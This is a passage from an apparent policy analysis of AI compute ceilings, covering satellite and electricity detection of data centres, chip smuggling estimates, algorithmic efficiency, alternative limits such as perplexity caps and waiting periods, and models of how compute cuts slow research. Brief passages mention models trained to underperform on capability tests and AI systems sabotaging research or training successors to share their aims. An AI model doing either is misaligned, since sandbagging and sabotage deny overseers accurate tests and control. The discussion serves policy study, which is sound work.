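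Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1 megawatt, the chillers resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, the installation fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

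The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore doesn't show whether the software can recognise sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, so even a large site can be hard to recognise.

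Electricity records can point to a possible data centre by showing a load that stays nearly constant day and night, unlike that of most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills, cold stores and hospitals also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim's estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A data centre of 100 kilowatts is also hard to distinguish from millions of mid-sized businesses.

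Using both methods narrows the search. Suppose inspectors examine a million buildings and each method wrongly flags 1% of them. Either method alone would leave 10,000 wrongly flagged buildings to visit, while requiring both methods to flag a building would leave 100 if the errors were unrelated. In practice the errors would overlap, because a hospital can have both large chillers and a steady load. Electricity monitoring also needs the utility's cooperation, whereas a foreign government can take satellite pictures without asking.

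### Sales records and whistleblowers

Sales records can reveal purchases far too small to see from space. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

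A sales record may show who bought the chips but not where they are now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, suggests also checking the suppliers of a data centre's other specialised components. It recommends combining satellite images and public information with inspections of suspect sites. A satellite image usually only gives inspectors a reason to visit a building, where they can establish what it contains.

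Whistleblowers can reveal what a site is for as well as where it is. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would probably adopt such a strict agreement only amid widespread concern about AI. Inspectors could also interview staff to check a government's own reports. But a cluster in a university basement might involve only a handful of people, so the chance that one of them reports it could be much lower.

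All these methods work less well against an owner who is hiding a site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

### What the detection limit means for a strict ceiling

At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They would reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes and to a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, assuming about 1 kilowatt per chip and no deliberate attempt to hide the site.

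| H100-equivalents | Power | Physical detection | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable by satellite | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Near the limit for satellites | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | No distinctive exterior | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | No distinctive exterior | 5 years | 495 years |

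Satellites reliably detect only sites with at least 10,000 chips, which is 625 times MIRI's limit of 16 for unmonitored clusters. A site just below that size could complete about 120 forbidden training runs in a year, and one that looked like a supermarket could complete one in a month. Satellites and electricity data are therefore not enough to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which would also depend on honest declarations, sales records and people willing to report violations.

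Physical detection works much better for higher ceilings. A site of 10,000 H100s working alone would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP and almost eight years to reach Aguirre's 10^27. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so governments may have to monitor fairly small data centres even under a higher ceiling.

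The 16-chip limit could be useful despite the detection gap. Possessing a larger unmonitored cluster would be a violation, so inspectors who found 500 chips in a warehouse would not have to prove what the chips had computed. Most companies would probably comply without a search, since they need to buy chips, rent premises and hire staff openly. The limit is weakest against a government or a well-funded group that is prepared to break the agreement.

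### Whether tracking new chips closes the gap

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain, because they consider this more promising than detecting secret data centres. If the factory records described earlier brought every new chip under monitoring, inspectors would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement. Those chips would gradually fail or become obsolete.

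Finding undeclared chips could take years. Suppose an agreement begins with 1 million undeclared H100-equivalents, no more chips escape monitoring, and a fifth of the original number fail each year. After four years, 200,000 would remain. If one owner held them all in a single cluster, that owner could perform 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours. The chips would be much less of a threat if they were scattered among thousands of owners, but inspectors would not know how they were distributed.

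The initial declarations would also have to be almost complete. If owners failed to declare 0.1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents already sold, about 20,000 would remain outside the system, and together they could perform 10^24 FLOP in 34 hours. If 10 million new chips were produced each year and 1% went unregistered, the number of these unregistered chips in use would level off at 500,000, assuming each lasted five years.

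Without compulsory tracking, smugglers have been able to bring large numbers of AI chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

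Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a central estimate of about 530,000. It then multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, and added an allowance for chips that didn't go through those sellers, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI thinks this is probably between 10% and 80%, and the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end.

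Much of the evidence remains unproven. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but explicitly claim that only $510 million worth reached China. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These counts do not show where the missing 50,000 chips went.

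Earlier estimates were lower but broadly compatible. The think tank CNAS (2025) put the smuggled share of the training compute China acquired in 2024 at between 1% and 40%, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's calculation of black-market sales borrows from the CNAS model, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though differences in how the two countries classify goods might explain part of it.

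These losses can't be used to predict how many chips would go missing under a treaty, because they happened under American export rules that China had no duty to enforce, and selling the restricted chips inside China was legal. A treaty that China joined could ban such sales and require both exporting and importing countries to keep a register of chips. The Megaspeed case suggests that comparing imports with an on-site count can expose missing chips, although by then it may be too late to recover them.

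Under a strict ceiling, even a small share of chips missing from the monitoring system can matter. A black-market seller told the New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Under a treaty, China would have to get the owners of smuggled chips to declare them, and the owners might refuse unless the treaty protected them from punishment for the original purchase. Foreign inspectors would struggle to check the declarations, because a supplier's records may end with the middleman who diverted the chips.

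## What better algorithms do to a fixed ceiling

Even if inspectors found every hidden chip, a fixed ceiling would restrain AI less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Effective compute is compute adjusted for this algorithmic progress, so if methods become three times as efficient, each FLOP counts as three.

### How long a ceiling holds

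Suppose a dangerous capability takes D FLOP to train with today's methods, the ceiling is C, and the FLOP required fall by a factor of r each year. After t years the capability takes D/r^t FLOP. It fits under the ceiling when D/r^t = C, which gives

t = ln(D/C) ÷ ln(r)

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a capability that now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP comes within reach once methods are 500 times as efficient. That takes 5.7 years if efficiency triples every year, and 1.5 years if it rises sixtyfold every year. The table gives the delay for this and other ceilings.

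| Ceiling | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 9.8 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not delay this capability. Lowering a ceiling tenfold lengthens the delay by 2.1 years at r = 3 but by less than seven months at r = 60. A tenfold error in D changes the delay by the same amount, and MIRI concedes that nobody knows D for a superintelligence.

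The delay starts when D is estimated, not when the ceiling takes effect. If a treaty took two years to come into force, 3.7 of the 5.7 years would remain at r = 3, but at r = 60 the capability would already fit under the ceiling.

The formula also assumes steady progress, but one discovery could bring several years' gains at once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this is possible. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he argues that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and that AI could help produce many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027.

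### Where the rates come from

MIRI takes the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and adds that more recent data appear to show a much faster trend, but gives no figure for it. The rates of 6 and 60 illustrate how faster progress would affect a ceiling.

One way to estimate r is to compare the training compute of models from different years that reach the same score. If one model took 10^24 FLOP and another matched it two years later with 10^23, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

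How much better algorithms appear to help depends on how performance is measured. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict the next token after pretraining, the main training run on a large body of data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. Those gains would appear in benchmark scores but not in prediction error.

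The choice of models also affects the measured rate of progress, because a developer who is catching up can learn from the leader's outputs. In the earlier teacher-student example, the student's own run took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the total including the teacher was 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the student's run would overstate its efficiency more than fourfold. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Rates measured among followers may therefore be much higher than the rate at which anyone could advance the frontier under a cap.

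Researchers achieved these rates without a cap, while their companies kept buying chips to test ideas on. A cap might slow that work, though help from AI might speed it up. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If AI help doubled the pace of efficiency gains, r would rise from 3 to 9 and the delay in the main example would fall from 5.7 years to 2.8.

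### Why training compute is a weaker guide

A ceiling also depends on training compute remaining a fair guide to capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) find in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They still consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release.

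Longer reasoning is one way to get better results from a model under a fixed ceiling on training compute. A model with 10^11 active parameters uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve a much harder problem. The training compute is the same in both cases, so the ceiling does not limit the gain.

Reinforcement learning adds to the training total, but an operation used for it may raise capability by much more, or much less, than one used for pretraining, and a single total doesn't show the difference. Reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary between training and inference, because much of the compute goes to generating attempts that the model then learns from. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's weights, with specific exclusions.

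On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Some of the gap may come from differences in investment, since developers presumably put most of their effort and compute into the reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes only that an acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

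Distillation and model-generated data further weaken the link between training compute and capability, because a small training run can build on the results of a large one. Surpassing the teacher model would be harder, and that step matters most to MIRI.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using them to track a particular level of capability. This approach suits a trigger threshold, but a fixed ceiling depends on the relationship between FLOP and capability, which they consider unreliable.

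### Dangerous AI on a personal computer

If algorithms became efficient enough, a home computer could be sufficient to run an AGI. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a forum post, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the researcher Steve Byrnes and the post's own author have all estimated that a current high-end personal computer could probably do so. If they are right, even MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s is far too loose, because those chips at full speed equal about 160 home computers that each perform 10^14 FLOP/s.

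The claim is about the least hardware that could physically suffice with any technology, known or unknown, and the post's author admits that it may be impossible to work out how much that is. Running a system is also much easier than training one. At 10^14 FLOP/s, a home computer would need 317 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so someone would have to train the system elsewhere or discover a far more efficient learning method.

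The efficiency of human learning is the usual reason to think that such a method exists. Suppose a system learned as efficiently as a person and ran at 10^15 FLOP/s, the full speed of one H100. Thirty years of experience would take about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. But the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s is uncertain, and evolution shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. The example shows that the ceiling may eventually be too high, but not that anyone is close to finding such a method.

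The post also argues that a strict hardware limit could backfire. An ethical AGI has to work out how its actions affect others, so it probably needs more hardware than one that ignores those effects. A limit set between the two levels would permit only the unethical kind. One commenter replied that the chance of a randomly created superintelligence being ethical is infinitesimal, so the gap hardly matters. Another noted that the hardware needed for an ethical system depends on what researchers know. The second objection is stronger, because a ceiling is meant in large part to give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe.

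### A falling ceiling and limits on research

Regulators could lower the ceiling on a schedule. If they divide it by s each year, the delay becomes

t = ln(D/C) ÷ ln(r/s)

as long as r is greater than s. In the main example with r = 6, cutting the ceiling to a third every year extends the delay from 3.5 years to 9. If the regulator sets s as high as r, the capability never fits under the ceiling. But if r is really 60, the same threefold cuts add only about seven months.

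A ceiling that keeps falling eventually restricts ordinary computing. If it starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year, it reaches 10^22 after 4.2 years, the level MIRI chose to avoid catching hobbyists. After ten years it is 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in twelve hours at 40% of its rated speed. A falling ceiling can therefore offset rapid progress for several more years, but not indefinitely without controls on almost every powerful computer.

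Restricting algorithmic research would reduce r. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a fixed ceiling of 10^24 would hold for 15 years in the main example. MIRI relies on this effect and expects training compute to track capability better while its research ban is in force.

Such a ban is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop an idea on equipment too small to attract notice. MIRI also warns that verification would be harder if AI systems able to do research were widely available. A researcher could then break the ban without a laboratory or colleagues who might report it. The ban would also hinder legitimate work, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous one.

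### Limiting something other than compute

Several proposals from 2026 would limit capability, timing or risk directly. None is in force as law.

| Limit | What it measures | Proposed level |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Pachocki) | How well a model predicts text or code | None yet |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Time before a much stronger model may help build others | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Older models only (AI Futures Project) | Time since a model finished training | About nine months |
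| Capability threshold (Amodei) | What a model can do, compared with its safeguards | None yet |
| Risk limit (AI Futures Project) | Assessors' estimates of existential risk | 1% a month per company, as an example |

### Perplexity

Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives GPT-4's score as about 0.91 on test data from OpenAI's internal code. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. A later model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

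Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. This would solve part of the problem with a FLOP ceiling, because a better pretraining method would get a developer to the agreed score sooner but not past it.

A limit on perplexity would not cover gains made after pretraining. As Pachocki acknowledges in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. A company could stop just short of the limit and put all its compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 shows how much a company could gain that way.

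Scores are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200 and predict the passage equally well, yet the second appears much further from the limit. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens would fix this, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its own models only because it used OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

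Companies usually try to make their models look better on tests, but under this limit they would want their models to look worse. A developer could leave out training data that resembled the test, or make the model's stated probabilities less confident without changing what it had learned. Testers could correct for the lowered confidence by rescaling the probabilities. To deal with the omitted data, they would have to inspect the training data or use secret tests on many subjects.

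Pachocki did not name an initial limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it.

### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic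 has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project's stricter version would let only models that finished training about nine months earlier help with AI research. If the best score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, a nine-month wait puts the AI assistants 10.5 points behind the frontier, a 90-day wait 3.5 points, and a 14-day wait about half a point. The gap widens if progress speeds up. The project also values the rule because it delays when AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims.

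Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a required 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, calls these highly uncertain medians. A 14-day wait would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that Amodei's policies would still let the industry get "dangerously close" to full self-improvement (Common Dreams, 2026).

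Lifland's estimate generously assumes that every small improvement has to wait. Amodei's wording covers only significantly greater capabilities, so a company could improve a model in many small steps and use each one immediately. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed its wait. Under the nine-month rule, a company might finish a model, wait out the nine months and then keep upgrading it, unless further training restarted the waiting period.

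Both rules also require auditors to decide what counts as helping with AI research. A company could present research as product engineering, or use the safety exemption to test a method that also improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this judgment, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to exploit.

### Capability and risk limits

Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A government agency would block the training or deployment of models that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. The thresholds would cover capability gains from any source, including longer reasoning. But the agency could fully test a model only after training, which is why MIRI uses FLOP. A company could also train a model to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training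 the model further on the tested tasks and using AI to review the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

A risk limit would regulate the danger directly. In the AI Futures Project's plan, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk each company poses over a future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company could then meet the limit by choosing a safer but less efficient design, a choice that a compute cap does not reward.

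In the project's example, each of three companies may run a 1% risk of catastrophe per month. If the risks are independent, the total risk over 18 months is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The project calls the monthly limit "enormously high", but thinks that even this might be extremely difficult to meet. A monthly limit also does not cap the total risk. If the companies took 30 months instead, at the same monthly risk, the total would reach 60%. A regulator would need to limit the risk of the whole transition, or lower the monthly limit as the schedule lengthened.

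Companies would have a strong incentive to influence the assessors, and no later measurement could disprove an estimate of 0.9%. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that companies could easily game risk reports, and accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses.

The AI Futures Project favoured a well-run risk limit in August 2026. But by the end of November, two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, were arguing that case-by-case regulation would fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They warned that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Lifland also prefers limits on the compute used for AI research, which auditors can check without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

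## How much a compute cut slows AI research

The efficiency gains that wear away a fixed ceiling might themselves slow down under a cap, because researchers test new methods by training models.

One 2026 estimate is that cutting a company's research compute tenfold would slow its progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how AI might take over its own development. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes the model. The cut applies equally to compute for experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs. If the cut came two years before AI could do all of a company's coding, the slowdown would be about fivefold.

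The estimate compares the cut with a freeze, in which the company keeps its chips but adds no more. The slowdown would be larger compared with a company that kept buying chips. A freeze alone can cause a long delay if it comes early, but it takes years to have much effect because the company loses nothing at first. With the parameters preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the model predicts that AI will take over all coding in 2030. Freezing compute at the start of 2027 delays that to 2039, but freezing it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031.

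### Where the sixfold figure comes from

The estimate treats AI progress as one continuous training run. Capability E, measured in effective compute, grows at the rate

dE/dt = T × S

where T is training speed in FLOP per year and S is the efficiency of the company's software. A better method raises the value of every FLOP the company spends from then on, but does nothing for FLOP it has already spent.

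Earlier models multiply all the training compute spent so far by today's efficiency. This works badly for a sudden cut. If the modeller cuts that total tenfold, the company seems to lose most of its capability overnight, although it still has its best AI model. If the modeller leaves the total unchanged, the calculation treats old training runs as if they had used each new method, and the cut slows progress by only about half or less.

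Software improves at a relative rate proportional to K^a/S^b, where K is research compute and S is the level of software. The exponent a measures how much extra compute helps research, and b measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The derivation below is a reconstruction that leaves out most of the full model.

1. Capability grows at the relative rate g = T × S/E. A k-fold cut divides T by k and leaves S and E as they were, so g immediately falls k-fold.
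2. Software now improves faster than capability, which raises g again until the two grow at the same rate. From then on, g is proportional to K^a/S^b.
3. Compare the company with one that only froze its compute, at the point where each reaches the same capability. If the first is progressing N times more slowly, it must have software k/N times as efficient, because E = T × S/g.
4. The company is slower by a factor of k^a because it has less research compute, and by a further (k/N)^b because its better software is harder to improve. So N = k^a × (k/N)^b, which gives

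N = k^((a+b)/(1+b))

With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, a tenfold cut gives N = 10^0.78, or about 6. The table shows the slowdown for other values.

| | b = 0.4 | b = 0.8 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (research needs no compute) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| a = 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| a = 0.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| a = 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

Even in the first row, where researchers need no chips to find better methods, progress slows two- to fivefold because the company still has to train its models on a tenth of the hardware. In the earlier example, the 70% and 25% rules came to an effective fivefold cut. On the illustrative values, that cut would slow progress about 3.5-fold.

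Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from the current rate of software progress. The other main input is the effect of experiment compute on that progress. Based on a poll of AI researchers, the modellers estimated that ten times as much experiment compute increases research effort about 2.5-fold, which corresponds to a = 0.4. The effect should be stronger once AI does the coding, because experiments then become the main bottleneck.

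A poll is weak evidence about a cut this deep. Few of the researchers have probably tried to do frontier work with a tenth of their usual chips, and the formula assumes that a is constant over the whole tenfold range. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out a likely response to scarcity, switching to research that needs fewer chips, which makes the slowdown look too large. But it treats training as one continuous run, when some advances require a developer to train a new model from scratch, and this makes the slowdown look too small.

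### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

Many of the compute totals are tiny. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP. Many of these nine were faster ways to do the same calculation, so checking them didn't require a full training run. Some of the nine still required a lot of hardware.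 ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, needed about 50 H100-equivalents.

Barnett found that about half of these innovations would have been possible if each researcher's total compute had been limited to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would have to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

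The papers leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each idea built on, and many of the later tests that showed the idea still worked in large models. The sample also excludes post-training and anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret. Barnett notes that the true compute totals must be higher, although the researchers could also have managed with less if chips had been scarce.

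Barnett's figures also suggest that caps would restrict research more in future. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP required rose about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware required rose about 2.1-fold, both faster than chips became cheaper. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 unmonitored chips is far lower, so it could affect research much more in 2028 than it would have in the 2010s.

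### How far the two studies conflict

Barnett's conclusion and the sixfold estimate can both be right because the two studies measure different things. Barnett counts which discoveries would have remained possible, whereas the AI Futures Model estimates how quickly a company would make progress. Suppose each idea takes 10^20 FLOP to test and one in a hundred works. A cap of 10^21 FLOP a month allows the successful test, so Barnett's method would count the discovery as possible. But researchers could run only ten tests a month, so they would need ten months to test a hundred ideas, compared with one month if they had ten times as much compute.

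The count also gives every innovation the same weight. Progress might have slowed very little if the half that fitted under the cap included the transformer and most of the other large gains, but a great deal if that half was mainly minor refinements. Barnett suggests that future work measure each innovation's benefit.

The studies suggest different values of a. If small experiments are usually enough, research depends less on compute than the people polled believed. If a is 0.2 rather than 0.6, the slowdown from a tenfold cut is smaller but still substantial, at about 3.6-fold. Barnett's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a cap can stop researchers from finding better methods, but weaker evidence that a deep cut would leave the pace of AI development unchanged.

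### Whether more researchers could replace the missing chips

A company that lost most of its chips might try to compensate with more researchers, or eventually with AI systems that do research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is close to 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

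A standard formula for research speed Y is

Y = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ

where K is compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula of this kind to find the fastest possible progress with unlimited researchers and fixed compute. If σ is 2/3, unlimited labour makes research at most four times as fast as today. After a tenfold cut in compute, the maximum falls to 0.4, so no number of researchers could restore the present pace. If σ is 5/6, the maximum is 32 before the cut and 3.2 after it, and AI researchers could more than make up for the missing chips. A modest difference in σ therefore decides whether a cap would survive the automation of research.

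Attempts to measure σ have been inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents what it describes as the first empirical estimate for frontier AI research. Its baseline model finds that compute and labour are strong substitutes, but the estimate of σ falls to about 0 when the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The result depends on whether researchers must test ideas at full scale, and the data on research compute and wages are limited.

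If σ were near 0, the share of their budgets that companies spend on compute would have fallen as chips became cheaper, and it has not. This is evidence against a σ that low, but companies also buy chips to train their final models and serve customers, so their total spending is an imperfect guide to what research needs.

Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the time needed to run experiments to hold back progress even if AI supplied abundant labour. They also thought AI could get much more out of limited compute by catching subtle bugs, stopping unpromising experiments early and testing ideas on smaller models. Their guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times today's, and they stressed their uncertainty.

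Other evidence comes from the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete with a given reliability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives the rule that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will too. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which fits the theory. But models in one family share much the same methods, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of training compute and does not directly test whether fewer chips would have delayed the discovery of those methods.

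In late 2026, economists were still studying how much compute limits AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, data, and compute for experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour and leaves the limits set by experiment and training compute to later research. The evidence that compute matters to research is fairly good, but nobody has shown that compute would keep limiting progress if AI could do the researchers' work.

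### What happens when the cap ends

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and methods that could cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an early attempt to quantify this, found that unused software efficiency was the largest overhang and the one developers would use up fastest.

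The size of the jump depends on what the cap restricts. Suppose a company had stored nine-tenths of its chips under the tenfold cut and then got them all back. In the simplified model above, its software would be about 1.7 times as efficient as that of a company that had reached the same capability without the cut, so it would progress about 1.7 times as fast as that company for a while. The danger is much greater if the company has been adding chips all along.

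In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the United States and China agree to hold back software progress from about 2030 and delay superintelligence until 2040, while they go on building data centres. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day.

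The second figure is doubtful because it applies a rule about tenfold changes to a ten-thousandfold change, and because some experiments take time no matter how many chips are available. But even an explosion ten times slower than Forethought calculates would be over in about six days, leaving governments little time to respond. Companies in the scenario must publish their research, and an international body bans the algorithms it considers too dangerous. Anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms at once, which would add to the jump.

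Governments also cannot assume that the deal would hold. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

### Mutually assured destruction of compute

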